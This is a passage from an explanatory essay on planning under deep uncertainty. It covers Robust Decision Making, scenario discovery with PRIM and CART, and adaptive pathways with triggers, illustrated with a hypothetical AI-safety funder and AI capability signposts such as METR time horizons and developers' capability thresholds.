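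McPhail and colleagues did not include satisficing in these percentages, but they report that *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) compared two regret measures with two satisficing measures. The regret measures tended to agree, but the choice of measure could significantly change which plan ranked first. Rennels and colleagues used only regret measures in their study of 100 climate models. They acknowledge that satisficing might change the ranking of their policies more than switching between regret measures.

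## Testing strategies in many simulated futures

Minimax regret and robust satisficing are rules for choosing from a list of strategies, while RDM, RAND's procedure for testing strategies in simulated futures, is a way of improving that list.

Analysts first frame the decision with the people who have a stake in it. RAND's analysts sort what they learn from these people and from published research into four groups, abbreviated XLRM. The table shows how Lempert and colleagues filled in the groups for their 2003 study of sustainable growth, and how the AI funder might do so.

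| Group | Sustainable growth | The AI funder |
|---|---|---|
| X: uncertainties outside the planner's control | Economic growth, the resilience of the environment, the values of future governments | When transformative AI arrives, how long new institutions take to become useful |
| L: levers, the actions that make up a strategy | Policies that cut pollution per unit of output | Urgent work, training and institutions, general preparedness |
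| R: relationships that link actions to results | A model of the economy, population and environment | A model of how much each kind of work helps, depending on when AI arrives |
| M: measures of success | Four indices of human progress | Points of benefit |

The analysts then sample many combinations of the uncertain inputs and simulate every strategy under each combination. Once a strategy seems to do reasonably well under almost all of them, they search for assumptions under which it fails. If they find a failure that the parties consider plausible, they revise the strategy and test it again. They stop when further changes bring little improvement, or when time or money runs out. The parties then see which strategies are left, what they would give up by choosing each one, and which futures they would be betting against.

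Predict-then-act planning starts with probabilities, but RAND's analysts leave them until this last stage, when only a few strategies and a few troublesome futures remain. The parties then have to judge only the probabilities that could change which strategy they choose.

### Using a model without forecasting

RDM depends on exploratory modelling, which Steven Bankes described in 1993. Modellers usually try to put everything known about a system into one model and use it as a substitute for the real system. When they know too little for that, they have to guess some of the details. Bankes argued that such a model can still show what would happen if the guesses were right. An analyst can run it many times with different guesses and study the whole set of results, without treating any single run as a forecast.

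A forecasting model fails if events turn out differently, but Lempert and colleagues think an exploratory model fails if it cannot produce a future that one of the parties considers plausible. They would rather include some impossible futures than leave out a possible one, because people can examine and reject an odd future if it affects the choice, but they can't learn from one the model never produces.

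Analysts can't try every combination of assumptions. RAND's model of sustainable growth had 43 uncertain inputs, and testing every combination of just a high and a low value for each would take almost nine trillion runs per strategy. Latin hypercube sampling covers the range of possibilities with far fewer runs. The analyst chooses the number of futures, divides each input's range into that many equal parts, draws one value from each part, and combines the values of different inputs at random.

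Suppose the funder wants five futures and assumes that AI will arrive within 30 years and that new institutions will take up to 10 years to become useful. One possible sample pairs arrival after 4, 9, 14, 21 and 27 years with delays of 7, 1, 9, 3 and 5 years. This sample takes one value from each fifth of each range, whereas a full grid combining every fifth of one range with every fifth of the other would need 25 futures. Build's institutions are ready before AI arrives in every future except the first.

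The sample shows where a strategy fails, but the share of failures depends on the ranges that the analyst chose, so this result does not mean an 80 per cent chance of success. If the funder extended the range of arrival dates to 60 years, Build's institutions would arrive too late about half as often in a large sample, even though nothing about AI had changed.

### Three attempts at sustainable growth

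In the RAND study, Lempert and colleagues looked for policies that would give the world both strong economic growth and a healthy environment throughout the twenty-first century. They adapted a small existing model, Wonderland, to represent two regions, the developed North and the developing South. In the model, growing populations and economies produce more pollution, while innovation reduces the pollution from each unit of output, a process called decoupling. If pollution passes a threshold, the environment can support fewer people. Nobody knows where the threshold is until a region crosses it. Governments that notice the damage then choose new policies according to their own values.

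Each of the four measures of success is an average yearly rate of improvement that gives less weight to later years. Two cover only the North and two cover the whole world. All four include income per person and length of life, and one in each pair also includes the environment. On the world measure without the environment, the rate for the twentieth century is 2.1 per cent a year.

The team first tested 16 fixed strategies, which sped up decoupling by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points a year in each region. One set of tests ran every strategy against 121 combinations of economic growth and decoupling rates, for a total of 1,936 runs. Slight Speed-Up, which added one point in both regions, had little regret in almost every future if only the North's income and length of life counted. On the world measure that included the environment, it had very high regret in most futures where economies grew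 faster than decoupling cut pollution. Crash Effort, which added two points in the North and four in the South, did well in many of those futures but wasted money where pollution would have fallen anyway. A wider search found that all 16 strategies failed badly in many futures on at least one measure.

Testing Slight Speed-Up only in a few published scenarios would not have shown that it could fail. The Global Scenario Group, which writes about sustainability, had described three very different futures: a continuation of current trends, a collapse into disorder, and a change in society's values. Slight Speed-Up had little or no regret in the model's versions of all three, and even prevented the collapse. But slightly different assumptions about growth and decoupling in the collapse scenario could make it fail.

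For the second round, the team designed strategies that set a target and adjusted policy to meet it. Under No Increase, each region had to cut pollution per unit of output as fast as its economy grew from 2010 onwards. The strategy did well in the first tests. The computer then searched from 500 random starting points for futures in which it did badly, and the team discarded those with implausible populations. In the worst future that remained, No Increase scored −7 per cent a year and the best alternative scored 6 per cent, a regret of 13 percentage points. The environment in that future could absorb almost ten times the current level of pollution, but the South stuck to its target while its economy collapsed, even though reducing pollution there cost about ten times as much as it had in the past.

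The third round produced the winning strategy, Safety Valve, which had the same target but relaxed it if meeting it would cost a region more than 1 per cent of its GDP. Safety Valve could still fail, scoring −10 per cent in its worst case, where the best alternative scored −2 per cent. In that future, unchecked pollution caused repeated epidemics in the South, and later governments there did nothing because the model did not make them care about human health.

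The team left the revised strategy as it was and calculated how likely its failures would have to be before a planner should choose another. They kept the 2,278 futures with plausible populations from a Latin hypercube sample of 5,000. Safety Valve's regret exceeded two percentage points in 51 of these, where the best alternative had looser targets but enforced them at any cost. A planner should prefer that alternative only if each of the 51 futures is nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. The 51 would then have a combined probability of a little under a fifth, compared with about 2 per cent if all the futures were equally likely. Both figures depend on the ranges the team sampled.

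The funder already has a figure of this kind for Build, which does worse than Sprint once the chance of Short passes about 43 per cent. By choosing Build, the funder would be betting that the first adviser's estimate of 60 per cent is too high.

Finally, a panel of RAND experts tried to think of surprises that would defeat Safety Valve. They suggested a technological breakthrough, a global epidemic, and a generation that lived in virtual worlds and cared nothing for what people value today. None changed the team's view of the strategy, but allowing for a breakthrough lowered the required ratio from nearly ten to about five. Lempert and colleagues concede that with more time, or more changes to the model, the panel could have found a surprise that cast real doubt on it.

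### RDM does not settle how to choose

Safety Valve won because it had low regret in most futures, but a planner using minimax regret might not have picked it. When the team compared five strategies across the full sample of 5,000 futures, No Increase had the smallest maximum regret, even though it had higher regret in many more futures than a strategy with no targets. In the targeted searches, however, the worst regret found was 13 points for No Increase and 8 for Safety Valve. A sample can miss the worst future, and the search method was not certain to find it either. Minimax regret is therefore hard to apply in any large model, because the choice depends on a worst case that the analysts may not have found.

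Analysts also have to decide how to measure regret. Lempert and colleagues sometimes divide it by the best result available in each future, reasoning that losing $100 matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1 million. Using this relative measure would change the funder's minimax regret choice to Reserve. Split's largest relative regret is 50 ÷ 90, or 55.6 per cent, in the Short scenario, while Reserve's is 55 per cent, in Long.

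Other users of RDM set a standard for strategies to meet instead. Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied RDM to the mix of munitions the US military should buy. They looked for the futures in which each strategy did and did not meet its goals, and found one strategy that was robust across a wide range of them. RDM can support either approach because it mainly produces information about how the strategies perform. The parties still have to decide how much a failure in one future matters compared with a gain in another.

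### Letting an algorithm look for strategies

In the sustainable-growth study, people thought of the strategies and the computer tested them. Thinking of good strategies becomes difficult when a plan has many adjustable parts and the parties have several conflicting goals. In 2013, Joseph Kasprzyk and colleagues introduced many-objective RDM, in which an evolutionary algorithm proposes the strategies. The algorithm generates a batch of candidates, keeps the better ones, varies and combines them, and repeats this many times. It produces a set of strategies with different trade-offs, where any strategy that beats another on one goal does worse on at least one other. Analysts then test the whole set in many futures.

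The original version searches for strategies in a single reference future, so it may find ones that work well only there. One alternative, multi-scenario RDM, repeats the search in several futures where the first strategies did badly. Another, robust optimization, evaluates every candidate in a sample of futures during the search.

Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, compared the three methods on a standard test problem. A town releases pollution into a shallow lake, and the level changes each year:

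next year's pollution = X + a + Y + X^q ÷ (1 + X^q) − bX

Here X is the current level, a is the town's release and Y is a random natural inflow. The fraction represents pollution that returns to the water from sediment, and bX is the amount the lake loses naturally. Above a critical level, the lake stays polluted unless someone cleans it up. The town wants the economic benefits of polluting, but it also wants to keep peak pollution low, stay below the critical level and avoid sudden changes in its releases. It doesn't know the values of b and q, the mean and variability of the natural inflow, or how heavily to discount future benefits.

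Bartholomew and Kwakkel tried each method on three types of plan: a fixed schedule of releases, a rule that sets the release every year, and one that sets it once a decade. They tested the resulting strategies in 10,000 futures and recorded how often each one met a set standard for each of the town's four aims. For each type of plan, they then combined the strategies from all three methods and removed any that another strategy dominated. The table shows how many remained.

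| Where the algorithm searches | Fixed schedule | Ten-year rule | Yearly rule | Model evaluations for the fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reference future | 1 of 90 | 2 of 48 | 6 of 110 | 500,000 |
| Five futures, one at a time | 25 of 291 | 26 of 113 | 58 of 209 | 2.5 million |
| 50 futures together | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 22 of 22 | 15 million |

Every strategy from robust optimization survived, but the method needed six times as many evaluations as multi-scenario RDM for the fixed schedule and ten times as many for the two rules. Its strategies also tended to do worse in individual reference futures. Bartholomew and Kwakkel therefore recommend multi-scenario RDM for most purposes and robust optimization only for fixed plans where robustness matters most.

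Even when the search is automated, the results depend on which futures the analyst includes. With the ten-year rule, robust optimization produced strategies that polluted the lake too heavily, probably because its 50 sampled futures were not harsh enough. Multi-scenario RDM has the opposite risk, because it concentrates on futures where the first strategies failed, and the new strategies may fail in other futures. The lake problem is a poor test of this risk because all the strategies fail under much the same conditions. It also lets the town change its releases immediately, whereas a real infrastructure project can take years to build.

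### When the model is wrong

Critics can object that thousands of runs make a bad model look more trustworthy than it is. If the equations leave out something important, every run leaves it out too. A planner who would question a single forecast may be less suspicious of a chart that summarises 5,000 futures.

Lempert and colleagues, for example, considered using International Futures, a much more detailed model covering 162 countries, but its equations assume that markets and prices will keep allocating resources effectively throughout the century. The model cannot produce the breakdown of institutions in the Global Scenario Group's collapse scenario, so analysts could not use it to test whether a policy would prevent one, however many runs they made.

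One remedy is to use several models based on different theories. The team suggest checking whether a policy still looks good if the economy behaves as Milton Friedman claimed rather than as Paul Krugman claims. Rennels and colleagues apply the same idea with their 100 climate models. This approach works only if the models differ on the points that matter. If they all omit the same thing, their results will agree and still be wrong. In AI, where no model has earned much trust, analysts may not know what all the models have left out.

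Defenders also reply that RDM uses models to find weaknesses, which is less demanding than using them to predict. This reply is convincing when a run reveals a failure that people can understand and check for themselves. The No Increase strategy failed because it set a target without limiting the cost, a real flaw that a planner can see without believing Wonderland's projections for the next hundred years.

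The reply gives much less support to a claim that a strategy is safe. Lempert and colleagues argue that if the simulated futures are diverse enough, they will probably include a useful approximation of the real one, so whatever holds in all of them will hold in reality. But nobody can confirm in advance that the set is diverse enough. Passing 5,000 tests is good evidence against the kinds of failure the model can represent, but almost no evidence about other kinds.

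A wrong model can also suggest weaknesses that don't exist. Safety Valve's worst case required governments that ignored repeated epidemics, and a planner who took this literally might spend heavily to guard against something that happens only in the model. Someone has to check whether each important failure could really happen. This is easier with a small model like Wonderland, but small models can represent fewer strategies. Wonderland could not simulate spending on education or public health, so the study could not test whether either would have made Safety Valve more robust.

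## Finding the conditions under which a strategy fails

When a strategy fails in hundreds of simulated futures, a planner needs to know what those futures have in common. Scenario discovery is a statistical method for finding out. Analysts mark each simulation run as a pass or a fail, and an algorithm looks for a few simple conditions on the inputs that cover most of the failures and few of the passes. Those conditions describe a scenario in which the strategy is likely to fail.

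Researchers at RAND developed scenario discovery in the 2000s, and *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applied it to water management in California. In conventional scenario planning, a group first agrees on a few big drivers of change and builds its stories around them. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) objects that this can discard surprising combinations before anyone has examined them. In scenario discovery, analysts vary all the uncertain inputs first and shorten the list once they know which ones affect the result.

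### Peeling away the successes

Most analysts use the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM searches for a box, a set of limits on one or more inputs.

Suppose the funder simulates Build 1,000 times, varying when AI arrives (within the next 30 years), how long new institutions take to become useful (up to 10 years), and a few other inputs. Build fails to meet the funder's standard in 200 runs.

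PRIM starts with a box that holds all 1,000 runs, of which 200, or 20 per cent, fail. It then tests the effect of removing a thin slice, typically 5 per cent of the runs, from one edge. Each numerical input has two possible slices, the runs with its highest values and the runs with its lowest. Suppose the 50 runs with the latest arrival of AI include 2 failures, and the 50 with the quickest institutions include 4. Removing the late arrivals would leave 198 failures in 950 runs, or 20.8 per cent. Removing the quick institutions instead would leave 20.6 per cent. If no other slice would leave a higher failure rate, PRIM removes the late arrivals and repeats the process on the remaining 950 runs.

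After 27 slices, about 250 runs remain. The method is "patient" because each step removes so little that later steps can make up for a poor one. Peeling stops when no slice helps or the box reaches a minimum size. PRIM then tries pasting, which *Subgroup Discovery with the Cox Model* (2025) describes as peeling in reverse. The algorithm adds thin slices back to the box as long as this improves it.

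The analyst now has a whole series of boxes to choose from. These are some of Build's, with invented figures.

| Conditions | Runs in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| AI arrives within 15 years | 500 | 180 | 90% | 36% |
| AI arrives within 10 years and institutions take over 2.5 years | 250 | 150 | 75% | 60% |
| AI arrives within 6 years and institutions take over 5 years | 100 | 90 | 45% | 90% |

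Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box. Density is the share of runs inside the box that fail. For the box of 250 runs:

coverage = 150 ÷ 200 = 75 per cent

density = 150 ÷ 250 = 60 per cent

Analysts also want a box to be interpretable, meaning that people can understand and use it. They usually measure this by counting the boxes and the inputs each one limits. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) repeats advice from scenario planning to use no more than three or four boxes, each limiting two or three inputs.

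In the slides *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, Bryant (2009) notes that the three measures generally conflict and that no all-purpose formula combines them. The analyst therefore picks a box from the curve of coverage against density, based on what the box is for. A board checking for overlooked dangers needs high coverage. If it is about to pay for protection against the conditions in the box, it needs high density, because otherwise the protection will often turn out to be unnecessary.

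PRIM needs a small correction when some inputs come in categories, such as which company develops transformative AI first, because removing one category can remove a third of the runs. In an example from Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 30 of the 110 runs are of interest. The simple rule, which chooses the cut that most increases the density of these runs, removes a whole category and loses five of the 30. If PRIM divides the gain in density by the number of runs removed, it removes a thin slice along another input instead.

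### When a renewable energy target costs too much

The standard example comes from a 2010 paper by Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert. They studied a proposal for the United States to get 25 per cent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025, and looked for the conditions that would make it unacceptably expensive. They varied nine inputs to an existing economic model and ran it 882 times.

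The EMA Workbench tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the analysis on the original data and gets slightly different scores from the published ones. The policy fails in 89 runs. PRIM's tightest box contains 45 runs, all failures, but it misses half of the failures and restricts six inputs. The tutorial follows Bryant and Lempert in choosing a larger box with four conditions.

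| Input | Range sampled | Range in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of cheap biomass, in millions of tons | 450 to 1,000 | Below 756 |
| Price per ton of biomass once the cheap supply runs out | $90 to $200 | Above $150 |
| Change in transport demand when fuel prices rise by 10 per cent | −8% to −2% | A fall of less than 4.2% |
| Cost of producing biofuel, in dollars per unit | 67 to 134 | Above 73 |

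This box holds 87 runs, of which 67 fail, so its coverage is 75 per cent and its density 77 per cent. The condition on production cost excludes only the cheapest twelfth of the range, and its apparent benefit could easily be due to chance, according to a statistical test. Without this condition, the box holds 95 runs, of which 68 fail, so its coverage is 76 per cent and its density 72 per cent.

The target therefore costs too much mainly when cheap biomass is scarce, additional biomass is expensive, and people keep driving despite higher fuel prices. A legislator can understand and argue with that description, which would be hard with 882 rows of data. But 21 failures lie outside the box. When PRIM searched for a second box, the best candidate had a density of only 35 per cent, so the tutorial leaves those failures unexplained.

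### Trees and slanted boundaries

The main alternative to PRIM is the classification tree, usually built with the CART algorithm. CART cuts the input space in two at the value of one input that best separates passes from failures. It then keeps cutting each part until the pieces are small or nearly uniform. Every run ends up in some piece, and unlike PRIM, CART doesn't give the analyst a curve of candidates to choose from.

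On the renewable energy data, CART produces eight boxes. The box with the most failures has 61 per cent coverage and 64 per cent density. Adding the next best box raises coverage to 83 per cent but lowers density to 57 per cent. The planner then also has two descriptions to explain.

ter Horst and colleagues compared the two algorithms with HHCART(D), a newer kind of tree that can cut at an angle. They scattered 10,000 points over shapes whose outlines they knew, blurred the edges, and checked how well each method recovered the shape.

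| Shape | Method | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Tilted rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Tilted rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

They conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice, because the trees' higher scores came with more regions or more complicated rules. The evidence is limited because it comes from only two flat shapes, with a hand-picked PRIM result for each. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) reports that CART often beats PRIM on coverage and density, but that studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy.

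A slanted boundary can be hard to explain, as in ter Horst and colleagues' example of a rule that adds and subtracts multiples of economic growth, fuel price and investment risk. But it can also be the simplest description. Build fails mainly when institutions take longer to become useful than AI takes to arrive, and the boundary of that condition is a diagonal line on a graph of the two times. A rectangle fits a diagonal badly, so even if lateness were the only cause of failure, just 62.5 per cent of the box with limits of 10 and 2.5 years would fail. An analyst who suspects such a relationship can give PRIM the gap between the two times as an extra input. A single limit on that gap would then separate the failures from the passes.

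Other recent work tries to get more from a limited number of runs. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* describes methods that add new runs where more data would most help the algorithm, instead of spreading them evenly. *REDS* (2019) fits a more flexible statistical model to the runs and then extracts a box from that model. *Taxonomy of purposes, methods, and recommendations for vulnerability analysis* (Bonham, Kasprzyk and Zagona, 2025) compares methods by interpretability, flexibility and accuracy, and links interpretability to the purpose of the analysis.

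*Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (November 2026) addresses the failures that a box misses. Its method comes from formal verification, a field in which researchers prove that a system meets its requirements. The method keeps the regions fixed and draws a fresh sample to put an upper limit on the probability of failure outside them. For Build, 50 of the 750 runs outside the box fail, and the funder could use such a limit to judge how far to trust that figure. The limit would hold only for the probabilities used to draw the sample, so a funder whose advisers disagree about those probabilities would need a separate limit for each adviser.

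### How probabilities come back

Once the parties have a box, they have to judge whether its conditions are likely enough to justify changing the plan. This is a narrower question than when AI will arrive, and they can often answer it without a precise forecast.

Suppose the funder could add a hedge to Build by keeping some money for urgent work. The hedge gains 20 points on average in futures inside the box and costs 5 points on average in all the others. It is worth having if the chance of the box is above:

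cost outside ÷ (cost outside + gain inside) = 5 ÷ (5 + 20) = 20 per cent

The three advisers give Short probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If Short means that AI arrives within 10 years, and all three see a 90 per cent chance that institutions will take more than two and a half years, their probabilities for the box are 54, 27 and 9 per cent.

| Adviser | Chance of the box | Chance that Build fails | Average gain from the hedge |
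|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54% | 35% | 8.5 points |
| Second | 27% | 21% | 1.75 points |
| Third | 9% | 11% | −2.75 points |

The first two advisers now agree on the hedge, although one thinks the box twice as likely as the other. They don't need to resolve that difference or decide how likely Medium is compared with Long. The third adviser still disagrees, but the funder knows it could change her mind with evidence that raises her estimate above 20 per cent, or with a hedge that loses less outside the box. If the hedge lost only 1 point there, the threshold would fall to about 5 per cent and all three would accept it.

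Build succeeds in some futures inside the box and fails in some outside it, so the probability that the future falls inside the box is not the probability that Build fails. For the third adviser, more than half of the risk of failure lies outside the box, so discussing only the box would leave out most of the risk that should worry her.

These figures also treat all the runs inside the box as equally likely. An adviser who expects AI within two years would give most weight to the earliest arrivals, where Build nearly always fails and the hedge may be worth far more than 20 points. Advisers can therefore still disagree about probabilities inside the box. Dividing it into smaller boxes would help but would make the description harder to follow.

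People may also misjudge how likely several conditions are to occur together. In the renewable energy example, the three conditions that matter cover 56, 45 and 37 per cent of their sampled ranges. Treating these shares as probabilities gives about a 9 per cent chance of all three occurring together if the conditions are independent, and a 37 per cent chance if they overlap as much as possible. Scarce and expensive biomass could easily have the same cause, such as a run of bad harvests, so the parties need to discuss how the conditions are connected as well as how likely each one is.

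### Why a box can mislead

The input ranges that analysts choose affect the box as well as the overall share of failures. Suppose lateness is the only reason Build fails, and the analysts assume that institutions take at most 5 years instead of 10. The density of the box with limits of 10 and 2.5 years then drops from 62.5 to 37.5 per cent, because the sample no longer includes the slowest institutions, which caused most of the failures. Bryant listed sample design, and its relationship to a scenario's significance, among the problems that needed more theoretical work.

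The search counts every run below the pass mark as a failure, whether it is a near miss or a disaster, so a box may consist mostly of near misses while the worst results lie outside it. The funder can check for this by repeating the search with a lower mark. Ter Horst and colleagues report growing interest in sorting runs into more than two classes, which would let analysts separate mild failures from severe ones.

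Another problem is that a slightly different set of runs may produce a different box. The usual check is to repeat the search on random subsets of the runs and count how often each condition reappears. In the EMA Workbench tutorial, the three main conditions for the renewable energy policy reappeared in all ten repeats, and production cost reappeared in nine, even though it had failed the test for chance. Slides titled *a generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) include a much less reassuring check on the same nine inputs. Every input reappeared in at least half of the repeats, so the check did little to separate the conditions that matter from the rest. The slides also warn that PRIM tends to overfit, meaning that it treats accidents of the sample as real patterns.

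Several boxes may also describe much the same failures. On the renewable energy data, one of PRIM's three main conditions was the supply of cheap biomass, but CART never used that input and cut on biofuel yield instead. *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (2024) presents a way to search for such alternatives. If the funder found two good boxes that limited different inputs, it would need to know more about how the strategy works before paying to fix either cause.

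These checks cannot reveal a cause of failure that is missing from the model, but a cause missing only from the list of inputs may be detectable. Suppose AI companies sometimes hire away the staff of Build's institutions. If the model includes this as random variation but the analysts do not record it as an input, runs with nearly identical inputs will have different results, and a dense box will be hard to find with PRIM.

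## Plans that change when a trigger is reached

A planner who knows which conditions would make a strategy fail can watch for them instead of putting full protection in place at once. An adaptive plan includes some actions to take now and others to take only if they become necessary. The planner chooses a quantity to monitor, called a signpost, and the value at which the plan changes, called a trigger. The flood plans for the Thames and the Netherlands work this way.

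In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues described a method for designing such plans, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. The planner first finds each measure's tipping point, the condition at which it stops meeting its goal. Because a tipping point isn't a date, people who disagree about how fast the sea is rising can still agree that a wall will protect a town until the sea has risen by 10 centimetres. Here is an invented example.

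| Measure | Works until the sea has risen by | Years to build | Can be followed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present wall | 10 cm | – | Higher wall or barrier |
| Higher wall | 40 cm | 4 | Barrier |
| Barrier | 150 cm | 12 | – |

The planner then draws the possible switches in the style of a metro map. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, and the stations show where the town can switch to another measure. A pathway is one route through the map.

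The town has to act before a line ends, because the next measure takes time to put in place. This delay is the measure's lead time. If the sea rises by 1 cm a year, the present wall fails in year ten. The higher wall takes four years to build, so the trigger must fire by year six:

trigger = tipping point − yearly rise × lead time = 10 − 1 × 4 = 6 cm

If the council needs another year to approve the money, the trigger must fire by year five.

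A long lead time can also rule out a route. At 1 cm a year, the town cannot go straight from the present wall to the barrier, because the barrier takes 12 years and the wall lasts only ten. At half that speed the wall lasts 20 years, so the town can take the direct route if it starts the barrier by year eight.

The planner can therefore act without predicting when the wall will fail, but does need an upper limit on how fast the sea could rise. If the sea rises by 2 cm a year, it reaches the 6 cm trigger in year three and overtops the wall in year five, but the new wall isn't ready until year seven.

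### What a trigger is worth to the funder

An adaptive plan is one more strategy to choose from. Suppose the AI funder adds Switch, which starts with Build's training and institutions, keeps a small team ready for urgent work, and moves most of the money to that team if a signpost shows that transformative AI is close.

| Switch's payoff | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signpost is right | 70 | 50 | 90 |
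| The signpost is wrong | 10 (missed signal) | 50 | 30 (false alarm) |

If the signpost is always right, Switch's largest regret is 20 points and Split's is 50, so Switch is the minimax regret choice. But if the funder lists "Short with a missed signal" as a separate scenario, Switch's largest regret is 80, the same as Build's, and Split is the minimax regret choice again, no matter how rarely the signpost fails.

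The funder can do better if it has some idea of the error rates. If the signpost misses a real signal in Short with probability m and gives a false alarm in Long with probability f, Switch's expected regret is 20 + 60m in Short and 10 + 60f in Long. Both are below 50 when m is less than one half and f is less than two thirds, so even a poor signpost can make an adaptive plan worthwhile.

That result depends on having enough lead time. If the urgent work starts so late that Switch earns only 40 points in Short even when the signpost is right, its regret there is at least 50 and it has no advantage over Split.

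A lower trigger reduces missed signals but increases false alarms. With these payoffs, the largest expected regret is smallest when f is about 17 percentage points higher than m, so the funder should tolerate more false alarms than misses. However, the payoffs don't include the later effects of false alarms. A funder that has moved its money after a false alarm may ignore the next signal. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that false alarms also damage a warning system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards.

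### How much warning AI signposts give

The best-known signpost for AI is the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Over a one-year delay, the growth is:

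2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

Sea level rises by a roughly constant amount each year, but AI time horizons grow by a roughly constant factor. To set the trigger, the planner therefore has to divide the tipping point by the growth factor expected during the lead time. Suppose a safeguard must be working before models can do tasks that take a person 1,000 hours, about half a working year. The best public models reached 27 hours in November 2026. If the trend continues, they will reach 1,000 hours about 19 months later.

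| Lead time of the safeguard | Growth during the lead time | Trigger | When the trigger fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 561 hours | In about 16 months |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 315 hours | In about 13 months |
| 1 year | 10 times | 99 hours | In about 7 months |
| 2 years | 102 times | 10 hours | About 5 months ago |

A safeguard that takes two years to put in place will come too late if work on it starts only when the trigger fires. Triggers on this signpost therefore suit measures that an organisation can introduce within months, such as restricting access to a model. For a new regulator or a trained workforce, the funder has to start before the signpost shows anything alarming, or prepare enough that less remains to be done when the trigger fires.

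The measurements are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler, recalculated the trend after allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. At the current pace, an error that large would move the trigger date by more than four months in either direction, a large shift for a planner with seven months left.

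Equal multiples may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The irregularity lies mainly between 2 and 30 minutes, so it matters more for a planner who extrapolates from the early years than for one who sets a trigger at 100 hours.

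A signpost can also stop working just when the planner needs it. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* saying that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure above 16 hours. METR didn't publish an update with longer tasks until November. Each evaluation also takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not evaluate every important model.

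The opposite worry is that the benchmark will cause false alarms, because real work is messier than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a trigger based on the benchmark would fire about a year and a half before the same trigger based on internal work.

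Naam argues that the gap is growing. A planner could correct for a constant gap by raising the trigger, but a growing one is harder to allow for. METR's own results also show uneven progress. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A planner worried about automated research should therefore watch a measure of research judgement as well as the time horizon.

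### Capability thresholds as triggers

The largest AI developers already use triggers in their safety frameworks, which call for stronger safeguards when models reach certain capabilities. Mengesha cites Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical risk levels, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic has since moved away from using its levels as the main structure of its framework.

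Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, lists capability thresholds and, for each, what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. One threshold concerns the automation of AI research. A company can't tell from a single test whether it has been met. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if models normally improved ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold.

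The plan at this threshold includes ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, and systematic tests of the models' behaviour. Some of these take a long time to prepare, and Anthropic suggests that it may make sense to tie less demanding versions to thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

Anthropic reached this threshold in November 2026, and the preceding events show how hard it is to tell when such a trigger has been reached. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces these events through the company's reports and stock-market filings. In August, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR thought the company could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers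 at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 2 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. Eight days later it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

It is sensible to let expectations set off the trigger, because benchmark scores reveal faster research only after it has produced better models, which may leave too little time to respond. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check than test results. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. A trigger that fires early enough to be useful may therefore depend on evidence that the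 public cannot see.

### Relaxing a trigger when it becomes costly

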